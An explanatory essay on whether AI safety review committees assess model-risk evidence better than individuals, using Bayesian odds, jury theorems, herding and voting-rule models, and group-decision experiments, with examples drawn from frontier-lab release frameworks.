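# Do safety review committees judge evidence about AI model risk better than individuals?

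## The decision a safety review committee makes and how to score it

A safety review committee assesses evidence about the risks of an artificial intelligence (AI) model and recommends or decides whether its developer may develop it further or release it. AI companies have had written rules for such reviews for about three years. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) goes back to September 2023, and OpenAI published the first version of its policy that December. Both policies deal with the worst outcomes. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

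A group may do this job better than one person because its members know more between them and can catch each other's mistakes. But groups also lose information, follow whoever speaks first and sometimes convince themselves of things the evidence doesn't support. Psychologists, economists and statisticians have studied these strengths and weaknesses for decades in laboratory groups, juries and forecasting teams, but hardly ever in committees that review AI models. Their results therefore apply to a release decision only to the extent that the tasks are similar.

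### What the reviewers see and what they choose between

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the work in some detail. Before a release, staff run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether the model could help cause severe harm, for example through biological weapons or cyberattacks, and compile the results into a Capabilities Report. An internal review group reads the report and judges whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, which is a preset level of ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards or further review. One threshold is the ability to give meaningful help to a novice who wants to make a known biological or chemical weapon. Reviewers who find the automated tests inconclusive can ask for slower work, such as laboratory studies, outside evaluations or red-teaming, in which experts try to make the model do harm.

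If the model is over the capability threshold, the reviewers also need a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the harm could happen, the protections against each, how well those protections work and how much risk remains. They can then recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find the safeguards too weak and propose stronger ones. Executives make the final decision. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI is replacing the framework, so the details may soon change. But under any successor, someone will very likely still have to judge how capable a model is and then choose between releasing it, holding it back and testing further.

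*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, reports that after a few days of tests and expert assessments, OpenAI could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches that threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems with no human help. OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and kept testing. Less than four weeks later, the company concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra did meet the threshold but that its safeguards were good enough for release.

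A decision like this involves three tasks, which experimenters have mostly studied separately. First, someone has to work out how much one test result should change the estimate of danger. Second, the committee has to pool what different people know, which may vary widely. For example, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four outside organisations that now examine the company's models, safeguards and monitoring. Third, someone has to choose under risk, given a probability and two possible mistakes, one worse than the other. A group can be good at one of these tasks and bad at another, so a finding that groups reason better on puzzles may not apply to the final choice.

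### How far one result should move a belief

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, fixes how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is easiest to use with odds. Odds of 1:4 mean one chance that the model is dangerous for every four that it is safe, which is a probability of 1/(1+4), or 20%. ("Dangerous" is shorthand here for a model that would cause severe harm if the company released it with its present safeguards.) For a piece of evidence E, the rule is:

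$$\frac{P(\text{dangerous}\mid E)}{P(\text{safe}\mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{dangerous})}{P(\text{safe})} \times \frac{P(E\mid \text{dangerous})}{P(E\mid \text{safe})}$$

The equation comes from writing the probability of danger given E as P(E | dangerous) × P(dangerous) / P(E), writing the probability of safety given E the same way, and dividing the first by the second, which cancels P(E). The left side is the odds of danger after the evidence. The right side is the prior odds, meaning the odds before the evidence, times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the model is dangerous divided by its probability if the model is not. A ratio above 1 raises the odds of danger, and a ratio below 1 lowers them. A ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged, so even a striking result with that ratio is worthless as evidence.

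The same arithmetic works for the narrower question of whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, as the Astra tests illustrate. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of the ability to turn known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried about contamination, meaning that the test material might have been in Astra's training data. A weaker model trained on the answers might also get a perfect score, so contamination raises the bottom of the fraction and pulls the ratio down towards 1. OpenAI then built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, and it used two previously unknown flaws. A model without the ability would rarely do that, so this result has a much higher ratio than the perfect score.

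Reassuring results can also mislead, because a dangerous model can score low. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. Suppose that 90% of safe models and 30% of dangerous ones would score low on some benchmark. A low score is then a third as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one (a likelihood ratio of 0.3/0.9), which is real but fairly weak evidence of safety.

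### Three reviewers, one model

In an invented case, a committee of three, Ana, Ben and Carla, starts from prior odds of danger of 1:4. All three know that the model scored low on the benchmark just described, which has a ratio of 1/3, so the odds fall to 1:12. Each also knows one thing that the others do not. Ana has read a red-team transcript in which the model gave useful help after some rephrasing (ratio 3). Ben has seen a safeguard miss several harmful requests (ratio 2). Carla has heard from a biologist that the model spotted a laboratory mistake that usually defeats novices (ratio 4). The ratios can be multiplied because the findings are independent given the truth, meaning that among dangerous models, and likewise among safe ones, the presence of one finding makes the others neither more nor less likely.

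| Evidence used | Private ratio | Odds of danger | Probability of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark only | none | 1:12 | 8% |
| Benchmark and Ana's finding | 3 | 3:12 | 20% |
| Benchmark and Ben's finding | 2 | 2:12 | 14% |
| Benchmark and Carla's finding | 4 | 4:12 | 25% |
| Everything | 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 | 24:12 | 67% |

Judging alone, each of the three members thinks the model is probably safe, and their mean estimate of the probability that it is dangerous is about 20%. All the evidence combined gives odds of 2:1 that it is dangerous. The mean is too low even though each member reasoned correctly, because all three estimates include the same reassuring benchmark, while each worrying finding appears in only one. Averaging therefore keeps the benchmark at full weight and dilutes the worrying findings. Psychologists design experiments with this structure, which they call hidden profiles.

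The committee could reach 67% without anyone describing a finding, if the members knew exactly what they had in common. They would multiply their three individual odds (1/4 × 1/6 × 1/3 = 1/72), then divide by the shared odds of 1/12 twice, because the product includes the shared odds three times and they should count only once. The result is odds of 2:1, or 67%. Real committees seldom know so precisely what they share, and their findings are seldom so independent. For instance, if Carla's biologist had been reading Ana's transcript, and Carla's ratio of 4 already covered everything in it, multiplying all three ratios would count the transcript twice. The correct odds would be 8:12, or 40%.

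A committee can share all its evidence and still misread it. Suppose the three members share everything they know but treat each private finding as half as strong as it is, with ratios of 1.5, 1 and 2. The odds come to 3:12, so the committee's estimate is 20%, the same as if the members had shared nothing and averaged their estimates. An outsider who saw only the final number could not tell whether the members had failed to share their evidence or had misread it.

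### From a probability to a release

A probability of danger does not settle what to do. Let D be the cost of holding back a safe model (lost benefits to users, lost revenue, ground given up to competitors) and H the harm of releasing a dangerous one, and leave the two correct choices free of cost. If p is the probability of danger, releasing has an expected cost of p × H and holding back has an expected cost of (1 − p) × D. Releasing is the cheaper choice when

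$$p < \frac{D}{D+H}$$

When H is twice as large as D, the cut-off is 1/3, or 33%. Ana, Ben and Carla would each release the model, so they would vote unanimously for release, but the pooled evidence favours holding it back. At a true probability of 67%, the expected loss is 1.33 D from releasing and 0.33 D from holding back.

How much pooling matters depends on the stakes. In this example, H must be between half of D and three times D for all three members to favour release while their pooled evidence favours holding. If H were twenty times D, the cut-off would be just under 5%, and every member would hold the model back on the benchmark alone. A committee with that cut-off needs a lot of evidence of safety before it releases a model, and if its members don't pool their evidence, its typical mistake will be to hold back safe models.

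More testing is worthwhile only if the result could change the committee's choice. If H is still twice D, a perfect test reduces the expected loss by 0.4 D for someone who believes the probability is 20%, by 0.33 D at 67%, and by 0.67 D at the cut-off, where the two options are equally bad. So a committee near its cut-off has the most to gain from another round of tests. In the example, though, the members already hold the evidence that would change their minds, and discussing it is cheaper than running a laboratory study.

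The companies do not publish such numbers. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk but does not say what probability meets that standard. Anthropic has committed to explaining in its regular Risk Reports whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, which is closer to weighing H against D, but it also gives no figures. Two reviewers who agree on every test result and put the danger at 30% can still vote differently if one thinks H equals D and the other thinks H is ten times D.

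### Which parts have a right answer

The psychologist Patrick Laughlin placed group tasks on a scale from intellective to judgmental. Intellective tasks, such as algebra problems, have answers that can be shown to be correct, while judgmental tasks, such as choosing the best painting in a show, do not. Laughlin and A. L. Ellis argued in 1986 that an answer is demonstrable under four conditions: the group agrees on a system of concepts, it has enough information, members who cannot solve the problem can still recognise a correct solution, and members who can solve it have the ability, time and motivation to explain it. The distinction matters because much of the evidence in favour of groups comes from intellective tasks. Laughlin's *Basic Concepts In Group Problem Solving* (2011) reports that cooperative groups solve a wide range of problems better than individuals do, but it concentrates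 on problems with demonstrably correct solutions.

Capability evidence is partly intellective and partly judgmental. Running Astra's attack on a browser demonstrates whether it works. The arithmetic in the table above is demonstrable too, once everyone accepts the ratios. But the ratios are hard to establish, because nobody has a large collection of models known to be dangerous in which to count how many scored low on a benchmark. OpenAI says its threshold decisions rest on "holistic judgment" as well as test scores, and Anthropic concedes that one party's idea of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. The first of the four conditions is therefore not met. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, describes the goal of building safety cases, the structured arguments about risk that other safety-critical industries use, and acknowledges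 how hard it is to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Success would make some of the work more intellective, but weighing H against D will stay judgmental either way.

### Better than which individuals?

"Groups judge better than individuals" can mean at least four things. Hill's 1982 review of the experiments distinguished comparisons of groups with individuals, with the most competent individual, with the pooled answers of people working separately, and with mathematical models of performance. A review committee can be scored against four similar standards.

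The lowest standard for a group is to beat its average member, meaning that its error is smaller than the average of its members' individual errors. Groups usually meet this standard, though *When None of Us Perform Better than All of Us Together* cites research in which they had trouble doing so. *Let's decide together*, a paper on how people weigh present against future rewards alone and jointly, lists group advantages of this sort in problem solving, reasoning, estimation and perception, but slightly overstates the case by treating the general effect as beyond dispute.

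Beating the best member, which the same paper calls strong synergy, is harder than beating the average, which it calls weak synergy. *Cognitive Distance, Absorptive Capacity and Group Rationality* notes that groups are often less rational than their most rational member. Comparing a committee with its best member is slightly unfair in practice, because people usually learn who that was only afterwards, and on a single question the best member may just be the luckiest. It is the right standard if a company could have picked that person in advance and let them decide alone.

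The independent aggregate is the average or majority of judgments that people make separately, without discussion. It can be more accurate than the average member because errors in opposite directions cancel. If the right answer is 67% and two people say 50% and 80%, their average error is 15 points, but the average of their answers is 65%, which is off by 2 points. Feld and Grofman show in *The accuracy of group majority decisions in groups with added members* that a majority can be more accurate than its best member even when everyone who joins is less competent than that person. Because the aggregate requires no discussion, comparing it with the committee's decision tests whether the meeting added anything. The Psychonomic Society's *When two talking heads are better than two flips of a coin* describes an experiment on faint visual signals in which pairs did better than individuals, but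 taking the more confident person's answer gave the same gain without conversation. However, Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt report in *Why groups perform better than individuals at quantitative judgment tasks* that groups often beat the aggregate on numerical estimates, and attribute the gain to individual members becoming more accurate during the discussion.

Highest of all is the pooled-evidence benchmark, the probability that a correct reasoner would reach with every member's information.

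Suppose that Ana, Ben and Carla talk for an hour and agree on 22%. One experimenter could accurately report that the group outperformed individuals, because 22% is closer to 67% than the average member was. Another could just as accurately report that the group did worse than its best member, Carla, who said 25% on her own. The group's estimate is also about two points better than the mean of the three separate estimates and 45 points short of the pooled-evidence benchmark, and it leads to the release of a model that the committee should have held back.

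The benchmark is also a better measure than the outcome of a single case. When a committee correctly says 67%, the model will still turn out safe one time in three, and Ben, who said 14% because he knew less, will then seem to have judged best. This effect averages out over many cases, but companies do not release many models near a threshold. In a laboratory, the experimenter hands out the evidence and can calculate the right answer, but nobody can do this for Astra because nobody knows the true likelihood ratios of its tests. A company could ask its reviewers to write down their probabilities before they meet, which would at least give it the independent aggregate to compare with the committee's verdict.

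## What probability and voting theory predict

The oldest argument for trusting the combined judgment of people who decide independently is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published in 1785. Suppose a group votes between two options, one of which is correct. Every member has the same chance of being right, that chance is above one half, and whether one member is right does not affect any other member's chance of being right. Then the majority's chance of error shrinks towards zero as the group grows.

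Take five members who are each right 70% of the time. The majority is right when three, four or all five of them are:

$$10(0.7)^3(0.3)^2 + 5(0.7)^4(0.3) + (0.7)^5 = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837$$

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose which three or which four members are correct. So the majority is right 84% of the time, or 90% with nine such members. The gain comes entirely from different members making errors in different cases, and doesn't require anyone to persuade anyone else.

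The theorem applies only to questions with a correct answer, so it bears on the committee's reading of the evidence much more than on its weighing of harms against benefits. It also requires members of similar skill. If one member is right 90% of the time and two others 60%, the majority is right only 79% of the time, and the company would do better to let the best member decide alone. Average skill is a poor guide to how often the majority is right. Three members who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority in 78% of cases. Two infallible members and a third who is right only 10% of the time also average 70%, but their majority is always right. *More, better or different?* (2024) describes a theorem by the statistician Wassily Hoeffding that identifies the best possible mix of skill for any given average.

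When members are each right less than half the time, a majority vote is less accurate than a single member. Five members who are each right 30% of the time produce a correct majority in 16% of cases, and a larger committee does even worse. Experts probably do better than that over their whole careers, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that a person can be right about most cases and still be wrong about most cases of a particular kind, such as those with misleading evidence. If a dangerous model scores low on every standard test, most competent reviewers will conclude that it is safe, and a larger committee will be more likely to reach that verdict.

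### Errors that members share

The correlation between two members' errors, r, is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. With n members who are each right with probability p, the share of correct votes has a variance of p(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. For m independent members the variance would be p(1 − p)/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent members:

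$$m = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

Nine members whose errors correlate at r = 0.5 are equivalent to 9/5, or 1.8, independent members. Adding more members with the same correlation barely helps, because the equivalent number of independent members, m, can never exceed 1/r, which here is 2. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, reached a similar conclusion about numerical estimates.

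*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) approximates a majority's accuracy from the effective number. If each of the nine members above is right 70% of the time, their majority is right about 72% of the time by this approximation, compared with 90% if they were independent. The 72% is rough because the correlation doesn't fully determine how the errors cluster. If the nine share a single judgment in half of all cases and judge independently in the other half, their errors also correlate at 0.5, but the majority is right 80% of the time. Correlation then removes half of the majority's advantage over a single member, rather than nearly all of it.

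Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much shared errors weaken a panel of nine AI models from seven developers, all since superseded. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli scored them against the majority of 100 human labels. Their errors correlated at 0.39 on average, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent votes. The panel was right 72% of the time, no better than its best member, whereas independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, against the 0.02% predicted for independent judges. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators were worth between four and six independent ones, a better ratio than the models achieved. Review committees may not match that ratio, because their members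 work together and read the same documents, while the annotators were strangers labelling short sentences.

A secret ballot stops committee members from influencing each other, but it does not make their errors independent if they have all read the same report. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) shows that as such a jury grows, its chance of being right approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading, rather than certainty.

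Suppose the evidence points the right way in 80% of cases. Each member is right five times in six when it does and one time in six when it misleads, which makes each right 70% of the time overall, as in Condorcet's example. A majority of five is then right 78% of the time, instead of the 84% it would reach if members' errors were independent. Nine members reach 79%, and adding more never raises the figure above 80%. To exceed that limit, the committee needs another test, because extra members only add readings of the same results.

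### Combining probabilities

A yes-or-no vote discards most of what a member believes. Members who report probabilities convey more information, but someone then has to combine the numbers, and the right method depends on what the members have in common.

Let C be the odds of danger given everything that all n members know. Member i also has private evidence with likelihood ratio Lᵢ, and so, if reasoning correctly, arrives at odds Oᵢ = C × Lᵢ. Someone with all the evidence would multiply C by every private ratio, provided the private findings are independent given the truth. Since each Lᵢ equals Oᵢ/C, the pooled odds are

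$$C \times \frac{O_1}{C} \times \frac{O_2}{C} \times \cdots \times \frac{O_n}{C} = \frac{O_1 O_2 \cdots O_n}{C^{\,n-1}}$$

This is the general form of the calculation that gave Ana, Ben and Carla the correct odds of 2:1. If they forgot to divide, they would get 1:72, or about 1%, which is further from the correct answer than the 20% they get by averaging. The same mistake can also exaggerate a danger. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Chen, Peng and Tang, 2026) gives an example in which two experts start from common odds of 4:1 and each arrive at 8:1. Their combined evidence supports 16:1 (94%), but multiplying their odds without dividing gives 64:1 (98.5%).

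Forecasters sometimes correct an average by extremizing it, which means pushing it further from 50%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains why with a coin of unknown bias. Two experts each see a different toss come up heads, and each raises the probability of heads on the next toss from 1/2 to 2/3. Their average is 2/3, but somebody who had seen both tosses would say 3/4. A review committee that extremizes this way could easily push its average in the wrong direction. Ana, Ben and Carla average 20%, so moving away from 50% would lower their estimate. But each of them has private evidence that the danger is greater than the benchmark suggests, so their estimate should move up, away from their common starting point of 8%.

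The coin example also shows how the pooling rule can fail. For the two experts, the rule gives 4:1, or 80%, but the correct figure is 75%. The two tosses are not independent given the result of the next one, because all three depend on the coin's bias. Two worrying findings about a model may also share a cause, and a committee that multiplies their ratios will then overstate the danger.

The final probabilities alone may not determine the right combined forecast. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) describes a case in which the correct combination of two forecasts depends on how the forecasters' information overlaps, even though the same pairs of forecasts occur equally often in each version of the case. Chen and colleagues show that if the overlap could take any form, no formula that uses only the two reported probabilities can guarantee a smaller expected squared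 error, relative to an ideal reasoner's, than answering 50% every time. Their formula does much better when the experts' private evidence is independent given the truth and only the background is unknown. It multiplies the two odds and raises the product to the power 0.585, which cuts the worst-case loss to 0.026, from 0.0625 for a plain average. In the example with two experts at 8:1, it gives 92%, close to the correct 94%. A chair who has only the numbers can reasonably fall back on this formula, but a committee that can ask its members what they know and how they learned it does not need to guess how their information overlaps.

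### Votes cast one after another

In 1992 the economist Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published models of herding in which people decide one after another. Each person sees what earlier people chose but not why, and reasonably treats those choices as evidence.

Suppose that a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, that the two possible mistakes are equally bad, and that each member has one private finding, which points the right way 70% of the time. A member who ends up at even odds goes with their own finding. The first member has nothing else to go on, so that vote reveals the finding behind it. The second vote does too, at least when it agrees with the first. Now let both be "safe", and let the third member hold a worrying finding. The odds of danger are

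$$\frac{3}{7}\times\frac{3}{7}\times\frac{7}{3}=\frac{3}{7}$$

or 30%, so the third member votes "safe" as well. With a reassuring finding that member would have done the same, so the vote tells the fourth member nothing. The fourth is therefore in exactly the third's position, and so is everyone after that.

The first two findings about a dangerous model are both reassuring 9% of the time. If the first two votes disagree, they cancel out, and the third member is in the same position as the first. With many voters, the group settles on the wrong answer with probability 0.09/(0.09 + 0.49), or about 16%. A hundred people who vote in turn are therefore about as reliable as five who vote separately. This isn't visible in the final tally, which may be 100 to 0.

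Each member in the example makes the best use of what they can see, and nobody is timid or wants to please the boss. Information is lost because a bare vote reveals so little. Had the third member said "30%" instead of "safe", the fourth could have worked out that the third had a worrying finding, since a reassuring one would have led to 7%. The herd also depends on members speaking in order, so it can't form if they all write down their votes before anyone speaks.

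### Unanimity and vetoes

A company that worries about releasing a dangerous model might require every reviewer to approve. If five reviewers each vote according to their own findings, and those findings are right 70% of the time, a dangerous model gets through only when all five findings are wrong, which happens 0.24% of the time. But a safe model also gets through only 17% of the time.

Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) argue in *Convicting the Innocent* that jurors who care only about reaching the right verdict will not vote this way. The same reasoning applies to a release. Suppose safe and dangerous models are equally common, and releasing a dangerous one is twice as bad as holding back a safe one. A model should then be released only if the probability that it is dangerous is below one in three. Because one "no" blocks the release, the vote of a member with a worrying finding matters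 only if the other four have all said "yes". If those four voted according to their findings, there are four reassuring findings and one worrying one. The odds of danger are then (3/7)⁴ × 7/3, which is a probability of about 7%. This is far below one in three, so the worried member should approve.

If every worried member reasoned like this, all five would always approve and their approvals would mean nothing. The model therefore settles at a point where worried members approve with some probability s that leaves them indifferent between the two votes:

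$$\frac{7}{3}\left(\frac{0.3+0.7s}{0.7+0.3s}\right)^4=\frac{1}{2}$$

The fraction in brackets is the chance that a member approves a dangerous model, divided by the chance that they approve a safe one. The solution is s ≈ 0.36. The committee now approves a dangerous model 5% of the time, about twenty times as often as under honest voting. With twelve members the rate rises to 6%, whereas honest voting would bring it close to zero. Feddersen and Pesendorfer likewise find that a bigger jury can convict more innocent people.

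Requiring unanimous approval is the same as letting any single member block a release, so this applies to vetoes as well. The more colleagues a worried member has, the more reassuring their unanimous approval is, and the weaker the case for using the veto. If the committee instead needed unanimity to hold a model back, members would make the opposite mistake, suppressing reassuring findings and holding back more safe models than the simple arithmetic suggests.

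Majority rule gives the five members no reason to vote against their findings, but it releases 16% of dangerous models, compared with 5% under unanimity. Its expected loss is lower only because it also releases 84% of safe models, compared with 34%, and because this example treats releasing a dangerous model as just twice as harmful as delaying a safe one. If it were twenty times as harmful, the cut-off for blocking a release would be just under 5%. A worried member who put the danger at 7% would then block the release, and all five could vote honestly. With a sixth member, a worried member would again have reason to vote for release, because five approvals against one worrying finding put the danger at about 3%.

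People may not vote as strategically as this theory assumes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that voters may be unable or unwilling to strategise, and that many care about voting sincerely for its own sake. It adds that even a small concern for sincerity is enough to make people vote sincerely in a large electorate, where one vote rarely decides the outcome. That argument is weaker for a committee of five. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* reports a laboratory experiment in which groups of three and six acted as jurors. Under a unanimity rule, many subjects voted to convict against their own private information, roughly as the theory predicts, but the groups' verdicts matched the theory less well.

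A more serious objection is that the jurors in the model never talk. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan 1997; final version 2000) changed the model in two ways. First, it let jurors communicate in a straw poll before the vote. Jurors who want the same verdict on the same evidence have no reason to lie in the poll, and afterward they all know the same things and can vote sincerely. Second, it let a split jury end in a mistrial instead of an acquittal. A juror's vote then also matters when all the others want to acquit, so the juror can no longer assume that the others think the defendant guilty. With each change, Coughlan found conditions under which sincere voting is stable, and under those conditions unanimity makes fewer errors than any other rule. For a review committee, the nearest thing to a mistrial is a request for more tests.

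*Deliberative Voting* (Gerardi and Yariv, 2006) proves that when committee members can discuss a decision in any form before voting, every rule short of unanimity, from a simple majority to all but one, makes the same set of outcomes possible. The members can agree on a decision during the discussion and then all vote for it. No single vote can then change the result, so nobody gains by voting differently, and whether members reveal what they know depends on the discussion and not on the rule. Unanimity allows only some of these outcomes, because a single dissenter can still overturn the decision. The theorem covers only which outcomes are possible, so two committees with different rules might still settle on different outcomes from the same set.

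Coughlan's defence of unanimity depends on members having similar standards. Gerardi and Yariv describe a model by David Austen-Smith and Feddersen in which three members speak once, all at the same time, and do not know each other's preferences. In that model, majority rule leads to more information sharing and fewer errors than unanimity. The same could happen in a release decision. Suppose one reviewer thinks a release could do as much harm as a delay, and so would block it only if the probability of harm were above 50%. Another thinks the release could do ten times as much harm as a delay, which lowers the cut-off to 9%. If the first reviewer has a worrying finding that would bring the pooled probability to 30%, disclosing it would lead the second to block a release that the first still favours. The second reviewer's veto therefore gives the first a reason to withhold the finding. Feddersen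 told Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, that unanimity seems to encourage discussion less than some people had thought.

### A committee drawn from one company

Reviewers who all work for the same company are unlikely to make independent errors. They read the same Capabilities Report, probably hold similar views about which threats matter, and may have helped design the tests. If the errors of five such members correlate at 0.5, the five are worth about 1.7 independent reviewers. Four more colleagues would raise this to 1.8, while one outsider whose errors were unrelated to theirs would raise it to 2.25. But an outsider who only reads the company's report will share many of its errors, and reviewers with different employers may still hold similar views. In Kohli's panel, the two judges in each of the three pairs of AI judges with the most similar errors came from different developers.

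An outside group that runs its own tests adds new evidence, which can raise the ceiling that Dietrich and List describe. But the tests may share a weakness. If a model shows some ability only in response to an unusual kind of prompt, every tester who doesn't think of that prompt will be wrong in the same direction.

The pooling rule is also hard to apply in such a committee. One member may see a striking red-team transcript in the official report, another may hear about it over lunch and a third from a worried engineer, and each may think it is information only they have. Herding models fit workplaces well, because people often learn a senior manager's view before giving their own. A company can fix the order of voting in a meeting, but it has less control over what members heard beforehand.

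A single-company committee may do better than a mixed one if its members have similar cut-offs, as colleagues with similar incentives probably do. Under Coughlan's conditions, similar cut-offs make it safe for members to be honest with one another. But their shared cut-off may be wrong. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model does twice as much harm as holding back a safe one, so the right cut-off is 33%. If every reviewer owns shares in the company and counts the harm from delay double, they will all use 50%. They could then share everything they know, agree correctly that there is a 40% chance that the model is dangerous, and vote unanimously and sincerely to release it when they should hold it back.

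## Experiments on updating beliefs from evidence

The models in the previous section mostly assume that members read their own evidence correctly. Experiments can test that assumption. An experimenter who fills an urn with coloured balls knows exactly how much each draw should change anyone's beliefs about the contents, and can compare people working alone with people working together.

### Individuals, pairs and trios

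Charness, Karni and Levin (2007), in *Individual and Group Decision Making Under Risk*, used cards on a screen. A computer picked one of two states, Up or Down, with equal probability, and showed two sets of six face-down cards. In Up, the left set had four black cards and two white, and the right set had six black. In Down, the left set had two black cards and four white, and the right set had six white. A student turned over one card from the left set. The computer put it back and reshuffled, and the student then drew from either set, knowing the state had not changed. Only the second card could win money (30 cents), and the student learned the winning colour after seeing the first card.

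Suppose black pays and the first card is black. Black is twice as likely in Up as in Down, so the likelihood ratio is 2 and the probability of Up rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The right side then wins with probability 6/9 and the left side with probability 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3, or 5/9, so the student should switch to the right. After a white card, the probability of Up falls to 1/3, the left side wins 4/9 of the time and the right side 3/9, so the student should stay on the left. Because the prize is the same on both sides, choosing the smaller chance is a mistake whatever the student's attitude to risk. Economists call this mistake a violation of first-order stochastic dominance. Charness and colleagues counted how often it happened among 57 individuals, 30 pairs and 21 trios. The pairs and trios could talk and decide however they liked.

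| Task | Individuals | Pairs | Trios |
|---|---|---|---|
| First card had the paying colour | 18.8% | 15.4% | 7.5% |
| First card had the other colour | 39.9% | 32.6% | 10.8% |
| Both cases together | 29.4% | 24.3% | 9.2% |
| Students knew that Up had probability 2/3 | 30.2% | 23.0% | not tested |
| Students saw the final odds, 5/9 against 6/9 | 8.7% | 3.0% | 0% |

Trios clearly beat the average individual, the study's benchmark. The overall difference between pairs and individuals in the main task could have been due to chance. Trios also varied a lot. Half made at most one mistake in 30 rounds, while seven of the 21 had error rates above the 9.2% average.

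The last two rows come from simpler versions of the task. In one, students were told the probability of Up, so they didn't need Bayes' rule, but individuals made more mistakes than in the matching case (30.2% against 18.8%). Charness and colleagues found this puzzling and thought it might be a fluke. In the simplest version, a nine-sided die replaced the cards, and one option won on five numbers and the other on six. Individuals who had the calculation done for them in this way made about as many mistakes as trios that had to do it themselves (8.7% against 7.5%). A company might therefore gain as much from a clearer report as from two more reviewers.

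A harder standard is a majority vote without discussion. If three students had voted separately with the individuals' error rates, their majority would have been wrong 9% of the time after the paying colour, the easier case, and 35% after the other colour, the harder one. The trios were wrong 7.5% and 11% of the time, so discussion added little after the paying colour and a great deal after the other. The trios still fell short of the standard psychologists call "truth wins", in which one member with the right answer always convinces the rest. They would then have failed only when all three members would have failed alone, which is less than 1% of the time after the paying colour and 6% after the other.

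However, the experiment tests only whether people update in the right direction. If black pays and q is the probability of Up, the left side wins with probability (1 + q)/3 and the right side with probability q, so the right side is better whenever q is above 1/2. A student would make the correct choice whether they thought a black card raised q to 51% or to 99%. A review committee with a cut-off of 5% or 33% also needs to get the size of the change right.

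In a 2010 study, Charness, Karni and Levin found a similar effect of group size on the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two things together more probable than one of them alone. In the standard puzzle, people read a description of a politically active woman called Linda, and many think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Fewer people made the mistake after consulting one other person, and fewer still after consulting two. A small payment for the right answer also made the mistake less common among individuals.

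### What talking adds to voting

A group can decide differently than its members would alone for two reasons. The voting rule may produce a decision that differs from the typical opinion even if nobody changes their mind, and members may change their minds after hearing each other. *Group decision rules and group rationality under risk* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2016) calls these aggregation effects and communication effects, and describes an experiment designed to separate them.

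The economists put 156 students in Rotterdam into groups of three. Everyone first chose between lotteries alone. Some groups then discussed further choices and had to decide by majority, others discussed them and had to decide unanimously, and members of control groups kept choosing alone. Finally, everyone chose alone again. To isolate the effect of aggregation, the economists calculated what a majority vote would have produced from the three members' initial choices, so any further change had to come from discussion or practice.

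In one task, a lottery was better than its rival by the dominance standard, but the way the prizes were listed made it look worse. Initially, 43% of the students who would later decide by majority chose the better lottery, as did 32% of those who would later need unanimity. Majority votes on these choices would have produced the better lottery 42% and 22% of the time, so voting alone would not have helped and might have hurt. After discussion, the real groups chose it 64% and 49% of the time. Some of that gain came from practice, since simulated majorities in the control group also improved, from 34% to 48%. Baillon and colleagues conclude that aggregation and communication both reduced mistakes in this task, but their figures for the initial choices do not show a benefit from aggregation.

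Groups improved sharply when someone made an argument during discussion that amounted to dominance, which happened in nearly 40% of them. The other groups did no better than the control group. Members who had heard the argument also chose better when they were alone again, so they seem to have understood it and not just deferred to a colleague. Part of the difference may reflect who was in the groups that heard the argument, because under majority rule their members had already done better at the start.

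Other tasks tested whether people made consistent choices across two related gambles, as expected utility theory requires. Discussion had little effect in these judgmental tasks, but voting made groups less consistent in one of the two tasks. An inconsistent pattern rose from 39% of choices to 56% under majority rule and from 45% to 59% under unanimity. Much of the increase disappeared when the members chose alone again.

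Something similar could happen in a safety review. Suppose a committee considers two models that pose the same risk and offer the same benefits. Ana would release both, Ben would hold back both, and Carla would release the first and hold back the second. Ana and Carla outvote Ben on the first model, and Ben and Carla outvote Ana on the second. The committee therefore treats the two models differently, although most of its members would treat them alike.

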